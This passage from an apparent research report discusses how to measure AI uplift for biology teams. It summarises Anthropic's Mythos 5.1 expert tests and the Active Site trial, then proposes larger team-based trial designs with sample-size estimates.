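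There are also signs that people with some training gain more from AI than complete beginners do. The likely reason, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), is that they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while other users carried them forward. The biology experts who tried the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which on Anthropic's scale means that it saves an expert meaningful time and "fills gaps in adjacent domains". A small team that lacks one or two specialities needs this kind of help.

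The Active Site trial found no sign that participants with more background in biology gained more from AI. But nearly all the participants were beginners, so the comparison could show little about trained scientists.

### Testing teams instead of individuals

Anthropic has come closest to testing a skilled group. In an exercise for Mythos 5.1, five teams, each made up of a biologist with a doctorate and a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from experts, and the best general team beat one expert team on every measure. Of the nine participants who gave an opinion, seven thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

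Anthropic concludes that general biologists with AI largely made up for their lack of specialist knowledge in this scenario. The result is suggestive, but no team worked without AI, so it is unclear how much the model narrowed the gap. Perhaps the generalists would have done nearly as well with a library. Five teams are also too few to separate the effect of expertise from that of one talented person, and they produced only written plans. In a review of Anthropic's findings on Mythos 5.1, the outside group MCNAIR called for larger tests with people and independent assessments of the risk.

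A trial could vary team size to measure how many people AI replaces. Researchers would give teams of two, four and six trained people the same harmless project, which would need several specialities and months of practical work, and would give AI to half of the teams of each size. If pairs with AI finished as often as teams of four without it, the AI would have done the work of about two people on that project. To test whether AI can replace a particular specialist, researchers could compare teams with the specialist, teams without the specialist, and teams with AI instead of the specialist.

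Such a trial would need many people. If 20% of teams succeeded without AI and 50% with it, detecting that difference reliably would take about 40 teams in each group, or 120 people per group if teams had three members. Showing that AI is as good as a human specialist is harder, because a small trial that finds no difference may have missed one. If half the teams in each group succeeded, it would take roughly 300 teams per group to show that teams with AI do at most 10 percentage points worse than teams with a specialist.

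Researchers could use fewer teams by counting completed steps rather than only final success, or by having each team do one project with AI and a similar one without. METR still expects trials on expert teams to be much harder than the Active Site trial, because skilled people are harder to recruit, success in original research is harder to define, and the work needs closer supervision. But METR thinks such trials are feasible and that researchers should start testing designs now.
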